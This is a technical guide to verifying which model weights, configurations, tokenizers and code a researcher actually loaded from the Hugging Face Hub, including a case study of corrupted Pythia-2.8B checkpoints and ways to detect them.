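| 0.000001 | 57% |
| 0.00001 | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 4.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.45% |
| 1 | 4.5 parts per million |

The damage therefore depends on the layer. Both copies of Llama 2's configuration give an initializer_range of 0.02, the standard deviation of the weights before training. If the embeddings kept about that spread after training, their mean square would be 0.0004, and the output of the first normalization would shrink by about 1.1%. Gemma 7B multiplies its embeddings by the square root of its width, 3,072, as Daniel and Michael point out. With the same initial spread, the mean square of the multiplied embeddings would be about 1.2, and the same change in epsilon would alter the output by less than four parts per million. These figures are rough because training changes the embeddings, but they show why one can't say in general whether an epsilon error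 is serious.

The residual stream usually grows as successive blocks add to it, so a change in the layer norm epsilon has less direct effect in later layers. Activations at layer 20 still reflect whatever the early blocks computed differently. In other models, the whole effect can be too small to see. *Update layer norm eps*, by nielsr, corrected an epsilon to match the original implementation and reported that the model's output scores still matched in the tests.

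### Hashing the JSON

The easiest method is to run SHA-256 on the unmodified config.json. This is stricter than necessary because the digest changes with the order of the keys, the spacing, the library version and any other detail. hdnh2006's copy of the Llama 2 configuration came from a commit that set the model's path to a local one, so the field _name_or_path holds a single full stop where the other copy has Meta's repository name. This difference doesn't affect the computation. Publishers also add fields to suit other programs. ShieldGemma, a Google model for filtering harmful text, wouldn't load in vLLM because its configuration had no hidden_act, as a user reported in Hugging Face's *"hidden_act" required by vLLM for loading the model*. Google accepted the extra line, which changed the file's digest but shouldn't have changed what the Transformers library computes, because the model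 reads its activation function from a different field in that library.

Canonical JSON, the fixed serialization in RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* that also suits manifests, removes the differences that are only a matter of writing. A program that follows it drops optional spaces, sorts the keys of every object, including nested ones, and writes numbers and strings as JavaScript would. It leaves the order of arrays alone, as pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization* explains, because that order may carry meaning. These two texts, for example, hold the same settings:

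`{"rope_theta": 10000.0, "rms_norm_eps": 1e-05}`

`{"rms_norm_eps":0.00001,"rope_theta":10000}`

The second is already in canonical form, and the first becomes identical to it. Sorting the keys and writing the JSON without spaces, a common shortcut in Python, isn't enough here because Python writes 1e-05 and 10000.0 where JavaScript writes 0.00001 and 10000. The two methods would give different digests for almost any configuration with an epsilon in it. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists such number formatting among four recurring bugs in implementations, along with sorting keys by the wrong Unicode encoding, so using an existing library is safer than writing one.

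Canonical JSON doesn't remove the path, the version field or the extra line for vLLM. Hashing only the fields that affect the computation would exclude them, but the digest could then miss real differences. Few people would have thought to include `query_pre_attn_scalar` before Gemma 2 had an error in it. If a field is absent from the file, the library fills in a default, and defaults differ between libraries. EasyDeL, another library for running models, defaults to 224 for `query_pre_attn_scalar`, and MindNLP defaults to the exact GELU for Gemma. Defaults differ even within PyTorch's torchtune library, where the function that builds a Llama 2 model uses an epsilon of 1e-05 and the general `RMSNorm` class uses 1e-06. Two people could therefore hash the same selected fields, get the same digest and run different computations.

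### The configuration in force after loading

It helps to record one digest of the raw file and another of the effective configuration, meaning the settings in force after the library loads the model, fills in defaults and applies the user's changes. In Transformers, a user can read most of these settings from model.config, remove the path and version fields, put the rest in canonical form and hash it. The record should list the removed fields and the library's name and version.

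| Raw digest | Effective digest | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| differs | same | harmless edit | the line Google added for vLLM |
| same | differs | different library defaults or user overrides | Gemma's activation function |
| differs | differs | change to a setting that matters | Llama 2's epsilon |

A raw configuration file can misstate which function a model uses, as Gemma's did. It set hidden_act to "gelu", which early software read as the exact GELU function. Later versions of Transformers ignore that entry and use an approximation unless a newer field, hidden_activation, names something else. The library prints a warning about this. In *Update config.json*, risaxD19 took it for an error and proposed renaming the field so that the "gelu" entry would take effect. The reply explained that Google had trained the model with the approximation and that the old entry was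 there for historical reasons. The proposed edit would have switched the model back to the wrong function, even though it would have looked like a cleanup.

Even model.config may not show which activation function the model uses. In Hugging Face's *Gemma*, hidden_activation defaults to None, in which case the library uses the GELU approximation. A dump of the settings could then show "gelu" in a field the library ignores and no value in the field it reads. Settings that matter to the analysis are worth checking in the loaded model itself, for instance by printing the activation function in its first block.

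A program can also require a change to the configuration file. In *rope_theta*, viktor-ferenczi had to edit rope_theta in a local config.json to use a model with vLLM, and wasn't sure whether the program or the configuration was at fault. Comparing only the raw digests would show that copy as a mismatch, though the edit may have made the two programs agree.

### The tokenizer and chat template

A tokenizer usually comes as several files. One, often tokenizer.json or a file ending in .model, holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text. Another, tokenizer_config.json, holds settings such as whether to put a beginning-of-text token in front of every input. It may also include the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into one string with markers for each speaker, though some repositories keep the template in its own file. All of these belong in the fingerprint. Canonical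 JSON suits most of them. It preserves array order, which matters because many tokenizers store their merging rules as a list in order of priority.

The beginning-of-text token is easy to lose. In Hugging Face's example, Gemma's tokenizer turns "Hello this is a test" into

2, 4521, 736, 603, 476, 2121

where 2 is the beginning-of-text token. Without it, the model receives five tokens and each word moves up one position. In a model like Gemma every later token can attend to the first one, so its absence can change the activations at all the other positions. Daniel and Michael tried this with a knock-knock joke. With the token in place Gemma correctly answered "Gemma who?", and without it the model wrote "Knock knock."

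The opposite mistake is to add the token twice. If a chat template already begins with it and the tokenizer then adds its own, the input starts with 2, 2. According to AI Engineer's *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), this can reduce accuracy in fine-tuned models. Both files can be correct when this happens, because the error is in how the user's script combines them.

A change to the chat template can alter the input much more. The history of Llama 2's repository includes a commit that added a template "without default system prompt". A default system prompt is text that the software places before the user's message, so two people who type the same question can give the model quite different inputs if only one of their templates includes it. Some templates insert the current date, so the same template file produces different tokens on different days.

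Microsoft's Phi-4 had errors in both the tokenizer and the template when it came out. Willison (2025), in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, had noticed stray end-of-message markers in the model's replies before the explanation appeared. The tokenizer specified the wrong stop token, which affects how long the model keeps writing but not its activations on supplied text. The template always opened a new assistant turn, whether or not the caller wanted one. This affects activations, and it would matter most for a probe that reads the last token of a prompt, because that token would now be part of the assistant's marker.

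Publishers edit these files long after release. In ArthurZ's *Update config.json*, a maintainer changed a Llama 3 configuration "for consistency with the tokenizer", and a user who was concerned that the requested changes might be wrong asked for someone at Meta to review all the files for all the models. Rocketknight1's *Add response_template to tokenizer_config.json* added a field to the tokenizer settings of Google's Gemma 4. Judging by its name, the field concerns how replies are handled, so the tokens that go into the model may well be unchanged, but the file's digest is different.

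The library's version also matters. Version 4.57.2 of Transformers fixed an issue with some Mistral tokenizers, according to release notes that CodSpeed reproduces, so the same tokenizer files may have produced different tokens before and after the update. The most direct safeguard is to record the token IDs for a few test inputs, including a short conversation if the analysis uses chat. For a fixed dataset, one can hash the complete sequence of IDs. A match rules out any difference in the vocabulary, special tokens or template that would affect those inputs, even if the files differ.

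Conversion scripts can also pin tokenizer revisions so that later edits to a tokenizer don't affect new conversions. The commit in SemanticDiff's *Support Llama 3.2 conversion (text models)* specifies revisions for known tokenizers. It also changes the chat template and includes guidance to apply the same change to Llama 3.1.

### Code in the repository

Some models need Python code that comes from their own repositories instead of the library, and that code can override what the configuration appears to specify. For instance, the custom class in Hugging Face's *llama model* sets rope_theta to 10,000 and then tries to replace it with the value from the configuration. If that value isn't a valid number, the program prints a message and continues with 10,000. A fingerprint for such a model needs a digest of every Python file the model loads.

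Those files may not be in the same repository as the weights. One CodeLlama configuration on Hugging Face has an auto_map, a list of the classes to load, with this entry:

`TheBloke/CodeLlama-7B-fp16--modeling_llama.LlamaForCausalLM`

The part before the double hyphen names another person's repository, and the rest gives a Python file and a class inside it. The entry doesn't specify a version. If the owner of that repository edits modeling_llama.py, the digests of the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer won't change, but the next person to download the code may run a different function.

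## Repository revisions and the files a loader picks

A researcher who loads a model by name from the Hugging Face Hub gets the latest published version unless she requests an older one. To identify the weights she used, she needs to know the version and which files her software loaded, since many repositories hold the same model in several formats.

### Commits, branches and tags

Each model on the Hub is a Git repository. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. Whenever someone saves changes to a repository, Git stores a commit, which is a record of every file's state at that moment. It hashes the contents of each file, then hashes the list of file names and file hashes (the tree), and finally hashes the tree together with some details of the commit:

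commit hash = SHA-1(tree, parent commit, author, dates, message)

A commit hash has 40 hexadecimal digits. It depends on the parent commit, the dates and the commit message as well as the files, so two repositories can hold identical files and have different hashes.

A branch is a name that moves to each new commit. The default branch on the Hub is main. A tag, such as v1, names one commit and normally stays there, but anyone with write access can delete it and reuse the name for another commit. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a large-scale study of altered tags, cites GitHub documentation that describes moving the tag for a major version, and GitHub's security guidance to refer to other people's code by full commit hash. Hugging Face's libraries accept a branch, tag or commit hash as the revision, but only a commit hash always refers to the same files.

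### Pointers to large files

Git normally keeps every version of every file, so copying a repository with ten versions of a five-gigabyte shard would mean downloading 50 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that the Hub instead keeps large files in remote storage and puts a small text pointer file in the Git repository. The pointer contains the large file's size and SHA-256 digest, so you can look up a shard's digest without downloading the shard. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the digest comes from the file's full contents, so it should equal the output of sha256sum.

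The commit hash covers the pointer, which contains the SHA-256 digest of the weights, so the commit hash also identifies the weights. The commit hash uses SHA-1, which is weak against collisions, so a reader who worries about a dishonest publisher should also compare the SHA-256 digests.

The pointers come from Git LFS (Large File Storage), which the Hub used for years. Its drawback, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), is that it stores an entire new file after any change. Hugging Face bought XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS. The new system, Xet, splits files into chunks and stores each shared chunk only once. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes moved over in six months, and that Xet became the default for new users in May 2025.

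The move to Xet shouldn't affect fingerprints, because users still get the same bytes. Hugging Face's *Backward Compatibility with LFS* describes a bridge that reassembles the chunks so that older software can download the file from a single address. The Hub also shows Xet's own hash for each file beside the SHA-256 digest, and the two could be confused. The Xet hash depends on how Xet divides the file, so sha256sum won't reproduce it.

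### From a name to weights in memory

Suppose a script asks the Transformers library for "GroNLP/bert-base-dutch-cased", a Dutch version of the language model BERT from a group at the University of Groningen. The load goes roughly like this:

1. The library sends the name to the Hub. If the owner has transferred the repository, the Hub redirects the request to the new name.
2. If the script gives no revision, the library asks for main.
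3. The Hub returns the hash of the commit that main points to at that moment.
4. The library reads the configuration and chooses a weight file.
5. It looks for each file in a cache on the local disk and downloads whatever is missing.
6. It copies the tensors into memory, converting their number format if the script or the configuration calls for it.

The forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision a caller asks for from the commit it resolves to. Transformers tries to find the commit early and pass it to later steps, but uses it mainly to search the cache. When a file isn't there, the library may request it by the original revision. If that revision is main and the owner updates it during loading, the configuration can come from one commit and the weights from another.

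A single call is unlikely to mix files from different commits. But scripts usually load the tokenizer and the model in separate calls, and a researcher may tokenize her data days before she runs the model, so the repository can change in between. Downloading the whole repository with snapshot_download, a function in Hugging Face's download library, avoids the problem because it resolves the revision once and takes every file from that commit.

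### Old copies in the cache

The cache makes repeated loads fast, but it can also keep an old version in use. The library stores the Dutch model's files in a folder called `models--GroNLP--bert-base-dutch-cased`, following the naming rule in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. That folder contains a snapshot folder for each commit and a record of the commit that `main` pointed to when the library last checked. If the machine can't reach the Hub, the library uses the recorded commit.

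Many research clusters have no internet connection on the machines that run the models, so scripts there often load copies downloaded earlier. Two colleagues could run the same script and get different weights because one downloaded the model in March and the other in June. Putting a full commit hash in the script prevents this. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* treats only a string of 40 hexadecimal digits as a commit hash. If the file for that commit is already in the cache, the library can use it without contacting the Hub.

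Cached files can also be damaged or edited. The `hf cache verify` command checks for this by comparing the checksums of local files with those of the matching files in a Hub revision (Hugging Face, 2025). It can also check an ordinary folder. By default it only warns about missing or extra files, which makes sense because a loader seldom downloads every file in a repository. Users can add a flag to treat those differences as errors.

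The sample output for this command in Hugging Face's documentation shows 13 verified files for the model DeepSeek-OCR, in a cache folder that belongs to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The mismatch is presumably an editing mistake, but it's easy to miss, and a researcher could make the same one in her own notes. The command also doesn't show which of the verified files her program loaded.

### Which weight file the loader prefers

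The Dutch model's repository has weights for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks for running neural networks, and a safetensors version as well. In version 4 of Transformers, a script that loads a PyTorch model and specifies no format gets the first of these that exists:

1. model.safetensors
2. model.safetensors.index.json, with the shards it lists
3. pytorch_model.bin
4. pytorch_model.bin.index.json, with the shards it lists

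If a user sets use_safetensors to False, the library skips the first two. Earlier releases also skipped them on any machine without the safetensors package, so one script could read different files on two computers. The variant setting selects files with an extra label in their names, such as a 16-bit copy. Other programs have their own rules for choosing files, and a new release of Transformers could change this order. The simplest check is to point the cache at an empty folder, load the model, and see which weight files appear.

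The order matters because the files can hold different weights. An owner who corrects pytorch_model.bin may forget to update the safetensors copy, and the loader will then load the uncorrected weights by default. Both files belong to the same commit, so researchers who load different ones would report the same commit hash. Some Pythia repositories contain files whose weights don't match.

Sometimes the repository owner didn't make the safetensors file. Hugging Face's SFconvertbot account converts older weight files and offers the result as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. The Hub keeps each pull request under its own reference, such as refs/pr/2. If a user of Transformers version 4 requires safetensors and the main branch has none, the library can request a conversion and load the file from that reference. The weights then come from a file the owner may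 never have looked at, even though the user's script specifies only the owner's repository and no revision.

In EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* repository, the user hails uploaded pytorch_model.bin on 3 April 2023, and SFconvertbot added a safetensors version in a pull request, refs/pr/2, on 8 June. The safetensors file won't follow later changes to main unless somebody updates the pull request. Because people can add commits to a pull request, its reference is no more fixed than a branch.

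### A Dutch BERT whose vocabulary grew

In August 2021, a user named BramVanroy got a size-mismatch error when loading a model he had fine-tuned from the Dutch BERT. He found that the Dutch BERT's owners had updated the configuration since his fine-tuning and that the vocabulary had grown, so the embedding matrix in his checkpoint no longer matched the size in the configuration. Lightrun's *Revisions not working as expected* reproduces the GitHub issue he opened.

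He decided to go back to the previous commit, which the Hub's website showed as 61330c1, but Transformers rejected that identifier. The error message suggested that the model's name might be wrong and didn't mention revisions. BramVanroy then noticed a longer identifier in the page's address that began with the same seven characters. The model loaded when he used all 40 digits, 61330c1ca1aa3a688f8aa015059142a1b20d3f63. In October, Hugging Face's julien-c replied that the website now had buttons for copying the full hash. Readers who are given only the first seven characters still have to look up the rest, which they can do only while the repository's history is available.

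The reason for the change is in the commit message for config.json in GroNLP's *bert-base-dutch-cased*: "add missing char tokens to vocab (with embeddings close to [UNK])". The owners had added characters that the vocabulary lacked and given them embeddings close to that of [UNK], the token for text that the tokenizer can't represent. GroNLP now warns on the model card that the vocabulary size changed in 2021 and tells users of older fine-tuned models to load the tokenizer with the revision v1.

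BramVanroy was lucky to get an error, which happened only because his checkpoint contained the one matrix whose shape had changed. A sparse autoencoder or probe on the residual stream would have loaded without an error, because adding tokens doesn't change the width of the stream. On most Dutch text, it would probably have received the same activations as before. But a word with one of the added characters would have produced different tokens, and because every token in BERT can attend to every other, the activations for the whole passage could have changed.

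### How often people leave the revision open

Many developers don't specify a model version. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, used a detector to scan 692 open-source projects that use language models and found at least one unpinned model in 381 (55%). To test the detector, they had people label a sample of 381 files (coincidentally the same number). About 87% of its warnings about unpinned models were correct, and it found about 86% of the real cases.

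The 55% figure isn't the share of researchers who load unpinned weights from the Hub, because the rule also counts names such as "gpt-4o", which a company can redirect to a new model behind its own interface. The search terms for the projects included OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini. The detector looks at one file at a time, so it can miss a version that a project sets elsewhere. The figure is still good evidence that developers often treat a model's name as enough to identify it. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) studied 401 GitHub projects that reuse pre-trained models and found that the projects often specify those models inconsistently across code, documentation and configuration files.

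Once a model's name is in a project's code, it tends to stay there. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 projects. The set of models a project used changed in 406 of 2,814 steps between releases (about 14%), a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. The method detects models that developers add, remove or replace, but wouldn't detect new weights under an old name. If an unpinned name stays in a project through many releases, the model's owner has a long time to change what that name loads.

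Version numbers in model names don't reliably indicate such changes. Microsoft's June 2024 update to Phi-3 changed the weights but kept the name. A new version can also have the same weight files as the previous one. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that the weight files had changed in 67% of releases for one type of version (major or minor) and 48% for the other. Owners also commonly put each release in its own repository, so users can't find the earlier versions in a single commit history.

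### Abandoned names that somebody else takes over

If an organization deletes its account on the Hugging Face Hub, someone else can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI still offered for deployment although the author's Hugging Face account no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model under the original model name, with hidden code that opened a connection to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access, within a restricted container, to the machine that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

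Loading a deleted model causes an error until somebody takes the name. Transferred models are harder to notice because the Hub redirects the old name to the new one, so scripts that use the old name keep working. If the former owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same scripts load the attacker's model, with no error to warn users. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and now blocks their deployment.

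A full commit hash protects well against this. The attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, so a script that requests it will fail. The attacker could restore the commit by uploading the original Git history, but the hash would still identify the original files. The hash also protects against a well-meaning stranger reusing the name for a different fine-tune, which an interpretability researcher is more likely to encounter than an attack.

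### What to record alongside the commit hash

A commit hash fixes the state of every file in a repository, including the configuration, the tokenizer and any Python code stored there, but that state may be incomplete. In the history of pythia-2.8b-deduped, the user hails uploaded the configuration and tokenizer files in separate commits and the weights last, so the earlier hashes point to revisions with no weights to load.

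A commit hash is also a poor test of whether two people have the same weights. On the day of the bot's conversion, avi-skowron made a commit to the Pythia repository with the message "fix batch sizes and add paper", which was presumably an edit to the model card. It gave the repository a new commit hash without changing the model. The same thing happened when wietsedv added the vocabulary warning to the Dutch model's readme. wietsedv also has a repository under a personal account with what looks like the same Dutch model. It has a 608-byte config.json with the same commit message, but its history had 22 commits where GroNLP's had nine. Comparing the two repositories' commit hashes can't show whether the weights match, but comparing file digests could do so in seconds.

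| Situation | Commit hash | Digest of the weight file in use |
|---|---|---|
| The owner edits the readme | changes | same |
| Someone uploads the same files to another repository | different | same |
| The owner replaces the weights | changes | changes |
| Two programs load different formats from one commit | same | different |

A useful record therefore includes the full resolved commit and the SHA-256 digest of each file the program read. Readers can use the commit to find the files and the digests to check a copy from any source. If the requested revision was a branch, a tag or a pull-request reference, it is also worth recording, because it shows how the analyst arrived at that commit.

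The easiest way to collect all this is to download a snapshot with only one weight format before the analysis. The snapshot's folder is named with the full commit hash. If the script loads both the model and the tokenizer from that folder, later changes to main can't affect them, and the loader has only one set of weights to choose from. The analyst can then run sha256sum on the folder's files and save the output with her results. If the model loads Python code from another repository, the record also needs that repository's commit hash.

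## Checking a series of training checkpoints: the Pythia-2.8B corruption

Studying how a model changes during training requires a series of checkpoints from one run. Such a series can be wrong even if every file matches its published digest. This happened in Pythia, a suite that EleutherAI built for research on training. For its 2.8-billion-parameter model, some of the files had the same weights at every step, and others had the weights of a different model.

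### The Pythia suite

The original suite has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of text, and once on a version without duplicate documents. Models in the second group have "deduped" in their names, and the others are the standard models. Within each group, EleutherAI used the same batches in the same order for all sizes, so researchers can compare small and large models trained on exactly the same text.

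Each Pythia run lasted 143,000 steps, and each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. According to the web note *Pythia*, EleutherAI released the weights at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints (1 + 10 + 143). *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) searched all 154 for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

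Each checkpoint has its own branch in the model's repository, with a name such as step3000 that users pass as the revision. EleutherAI states in its readme that step143000 corresponds exactly to the main branch. In the repository of the deduplicated 70M model, however, the two branches resolve to different commits. Their PyTorch files have the same digest, but their safetensors files have different digests. A difference in header metadata could explain this, so the weights may well be the same.

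### Five generations of one model

In February 2026, William Li published *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, in which he tried to find out whether EleutherAI had trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the right data. Li wanted to resume training from the published step 0, so he first had to find an intact copy of that checkpoint. The Hub had five generations of 2.8B repositories, and three contained corrupted files.

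| Generation | Standard repository | State of the standard model | State of the deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b | no noticeable problem | no noticeable problem |
| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 | identical to generation 1 | identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | same fault |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduplicated one | no noticeable problem |
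| 5 | pythia-2.8b | single files have the fault of generation 4; sharded files are copies of the deduplicated model at the same step | no noticeable problem |

The "neox-ckpt" repositories hold checkpoints in the format of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software. Li concluded from the weights that the first two generations came from one training setup and the last three from another. The third generation does not fit this grouping well, because its files are copies from the earlier run.

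The fifth generation matters most because people get it when they load "EleutherAI/pythia-2.8b". Suppose a researcher measures some ability of the standard model at steps 1,000, 16,000 and 143,000. If her software reads the single files, she gets the same score three times, because each file contains the same finished or nearly finished model. If it reads the sharded files, she gets a believable learning curve, but for the deduplicated model. If she then compares the two models to measure the effect of deduplication, she will find no difference at any step and could mistake that for a real finding.

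Which error a study inherits therefore depends on the file its software prefers, and version 4 of Transformers takes the single file first.

The single-file error is fairly easy to notice if someone looks at step 0. An untrained model spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its average loss should be near ln(50,000), or 10.8. If a step-0 checkpoint writes fluent English, it has the wrong weights. But a researcher who starts at step 1,000, or who only collects activations, may never check the loss or text output at step 0.

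Missing files cause less trouble because loading fails and someone reports it. In the Hub thread *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, yumpus listed ten steps of the 12B model and one step of the 1B model, step 116,000, that had no weights. The maintainer hails uploaded the 12B files and promised the 1B file. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) later reported a defect in Pythia-1B at the same step and masked the measurements that depend on it. The defect may be unrelated to the late upload, but checkpoints that were replaced by hand should be checked more closely than their neighbours.

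### Requiring every digest in a series to differ

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used a simple rule that catches repeated checkpoints. The study asks when in training a probe can first read a piece of information from the residual stream, and when a researcher can first change the model's answers by adding a vector in the direction the probe reads. It covers six Pythia sizes at eight steps each, from 1,000 to 143,000. Before using a weight file, the program hashed its contents, and it required all the digests in one model's series to be different:

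h(i) ≠ h(j) whenever i ≠ j

Here h(i) is the digest of checkpoint i. Eight checkpoints make 28 pairs, but a program only has to count the distinct digests and stop if there are fewer than eight. The rule needs no trusted list of correct digests, because a thousand steps of training will change at least some weights.

The rule flagged the standard pythia-2.8b before the study had produced any of the data for testing its hypotheses. Xun quarantined the files, voided the manifests that included them, and pinned a different revision that passed. New manifests replaced the old ones, and an append-only log recorded the incident.

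Without the check, the 2.8B results could not have shown how the model changed during training. The study measured how well the model's own output scores separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 2.8B model, this measure rose from 0.534 at step 1,000 to 0.968 at step 143,000. Eight copies of one checkpoint would have given the same value at every step. The study also found four cases, all in the first 2,000 steps, in which steering significantly pushed the answers the wrong way. Two of the four are for the 2.8B model, so they depend on those checkpoints being from early in training.

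Xun describes the replacement only as a verified, healthy revision, so readers can't tell whether the 2.8B results are for the standard model, the deduplicated one or the older v0 run. Any of these could have eight distinct digests at those steps. The full repository name and commit would have identified which one Xun used.

### Where the two accounts differ

Xun describes the safetensors and .bin files in the standard repository as byte-for-byte clones of one another, but the two files on the main branch differ. The digest of model.safetensors begins with ab496f1c in EleutherAI's *Adding safetensors variant of this model*, and the digest of the .bin file begins with 36f0f93d in EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b / pytorch_model.bin*. Xun may have meant that each file was the same from one step to the next, which is what Li reported.

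The two accounts agree that the sharded files are copies of the deduplicated model at the same step. Copies of eight different checkpoints have eight different digests, so the sharded files can't have triggered the distinctness rule. The single files must have triggered it.

Xun also cites issue 195 in EleutherAI's Pythia repository on GitHub, dated 6 March 2026. According to its title, the "PT" checkpoints, presumably the PyTorch files, are the same from step 0 to step 6300. The suite has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the reporter may have left out a zero or given a rough figure. The title supports Li's account of the .bin files, but only for part of the training run, while Li describes the whole run. It doesn't support Xun's wording if Xun means that the two formats match each other.

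### Copies from another model

Detecting this corruption requires comparing checkpoints that should differ, rather than two copies of the same checkpoint. Pinning a commit would not have helped, because the pinned commit would have contained the corrupted files, and their hashes would have matched the expected digests.

For the sharded files, that means comparing models as well as steps. A researcher can put the digests for both 2.8B models into one list, with the model and step beside each, and search for duplicates. The search would match the standard model at step 16,000 with the deduplicated model at the same step. If she searched only the standard series, she would find nothing wrong, even if she included all 154 checkpoints.

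This check requires very little downloading because the Hub's pointer files contain the digests. The weights themselves would come to about 875 gigabytes for 154 checkpoints, if each is the size of the single 5.68-gigabyte weight file on the main branch. Comparing file digests finds only exact copies of files, so someone who has already downloaded the weights should compare root digests too.

A few matches don't indicate an error. The final step and the main branch are supposed to hold the same weights, so a program should leave one of them out. Two of the earliest checkpoints might also match, because training software that uses 16-bit numbers often skips an update when the gradients overflow. Neither reason would explain a match between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

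Digests can't detect near copies, such as the single files in the standard repository, which were almost identical to the final deduplicated model. The digest of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped / pytorch_model.bin* begins with d9f83759, which doesn't resemble the standard model's 36f0f93d.

Li found the near copy by comparing the weights numerically. He joined all of a model's weights into one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between two such vectors a and b:

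cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The suspicious files scored above 0.99 against the final deduplicated checkpoint. The standard and deduplicated models of the v0 generation, which came from separate runs, scored only about 0.45 against each other. The files may hold another late checkpoint of the deduplicated run, since neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training should be very similar, but Li doesn't identify their source.

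| Fault | Digest against the publisher's | Distinct digests within the series | Digests across models | Cosine similarity across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint repeated at every step | misses it | catches it | may miss it | may miss it |
| Whole series copied from another model | misses it | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| Near copy of another model's checkpoint | misses it | misses it | misses it | catches it |

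Computing the last column requires downloading both models. Interpreting it requires some idea of what similarity is normal, because two runs that start from the same initial weights can be very similar early on. The v0 standard and deduplicated models score 0.993 against each other at step 1,000, so a threshold of 0.99 would raise a false alarm.

### Repairs and affected studies

EleutherAI was repairing the corrupted files when Li published the audit. The public record doesn't clearly show whether the repair is complete. In December 2025, the main branch of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* was still at commit 2a259cd, with the two single files and no shards. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of external memory for language models, pins the same repository at a commit beginning dbe7ae300a54. Somebody may have replaced the weights in between, but an edit to the readme would also produce a new commit, and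 the study could have pinned a commit from another branch.

*ASCENT*'s programs hash each weight file before loading it and stop if the digest is wrong. The table of pinned models lists only the commit for pythia-2.8b, and the digests are in the records that accompany the results. Anyone with those records could check whether the study used the earlier safetensors file, which has the digest ab496f1c. A different digest would show that the file had changed, but confirming that the change was a repair would require comparing the checkpoint with others.

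People who used only the finished model may also have had the wrong weights. EleutherAI's *Commit History* (2023) dates the .bin file on the standard model's main branch to 3 April 2023. If main corresponds to step143000, as the readme says, then for nearly three years "pythia-2.8b" may have loaded a model closely related to the finished deduplicated one. An analysis of that file would still be valid as an analysis of a 2.8B language model, and would be wrong only where it relied on the file being the standard one.

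It is hard to say which published results were affected. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) calculated word probabilities for the 2.8B model at 20 training steps, from 0 to 143,000. If the researchers loaded the single files, all 20 sets of probabilities would have been identical, which would have stood out beside the results for nine other model sizes. If they loaded the sharded files, they would have seen a normal curve from the deduplicated model and had no reason to suspect an error. Using the deduplicated model by mistake would probably not overturn a finding that models of many sizes go through similar phases, but it would invalidate a finding about duplicate data.

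That study may have inherited another mix-up, which EleutherAI corrected in late February 2026. Until then, the repositories for the standard 14M and 31M models held models trained on deduplicated data. *Pythia* traces the consequences for PolyPythias, a project that trained several small models nine more times each, with different random seeds. The nine new runs used the standard data, so they differed from the original 14M and 31M models in dataset as well as seed. The 2025 study grouped the original and the nine new runs in the same way, so it presumably mixed the two datasets too. The commit hashes recorded in PolyPythias's archived evaluations show that the project used the deduplicated models, even though the same names now point to different weights.

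### Retraining a model to find out what it learned from

The deduplicated 2.8B files passed every check above, but Li had set out to test which text EleutherAI had trained the model on, and a digest does not record that. Other researchers had traced the data behind open models and suspected that this one was trained on the wrong version of the Pile.

Li started from the published step 0, trained on each version of the data, and checked which run ended nearer to the published weights. Starting from the same checkpoint removed any difference in initialization. He used the original versions of the training software, which EleutherAI helped to identify. He measured cosine similarity and also the L2 distance, ‖a − b‖, which reflects the size of the weights as well as their direction.

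EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs. Li had at most 16, so each GPU had to process several small batches in turn before each weight update. This changes the rounding, and none of his runs reproduced the published weights exactly. The table gives his results for the 2.8B model by the number of small batches each GPU processed per update, which was one in the original run.

| Small batches per update | Cosine, standard data | Cosine, deduplicated data | L2, standard data | L2, deduplicated data |
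|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

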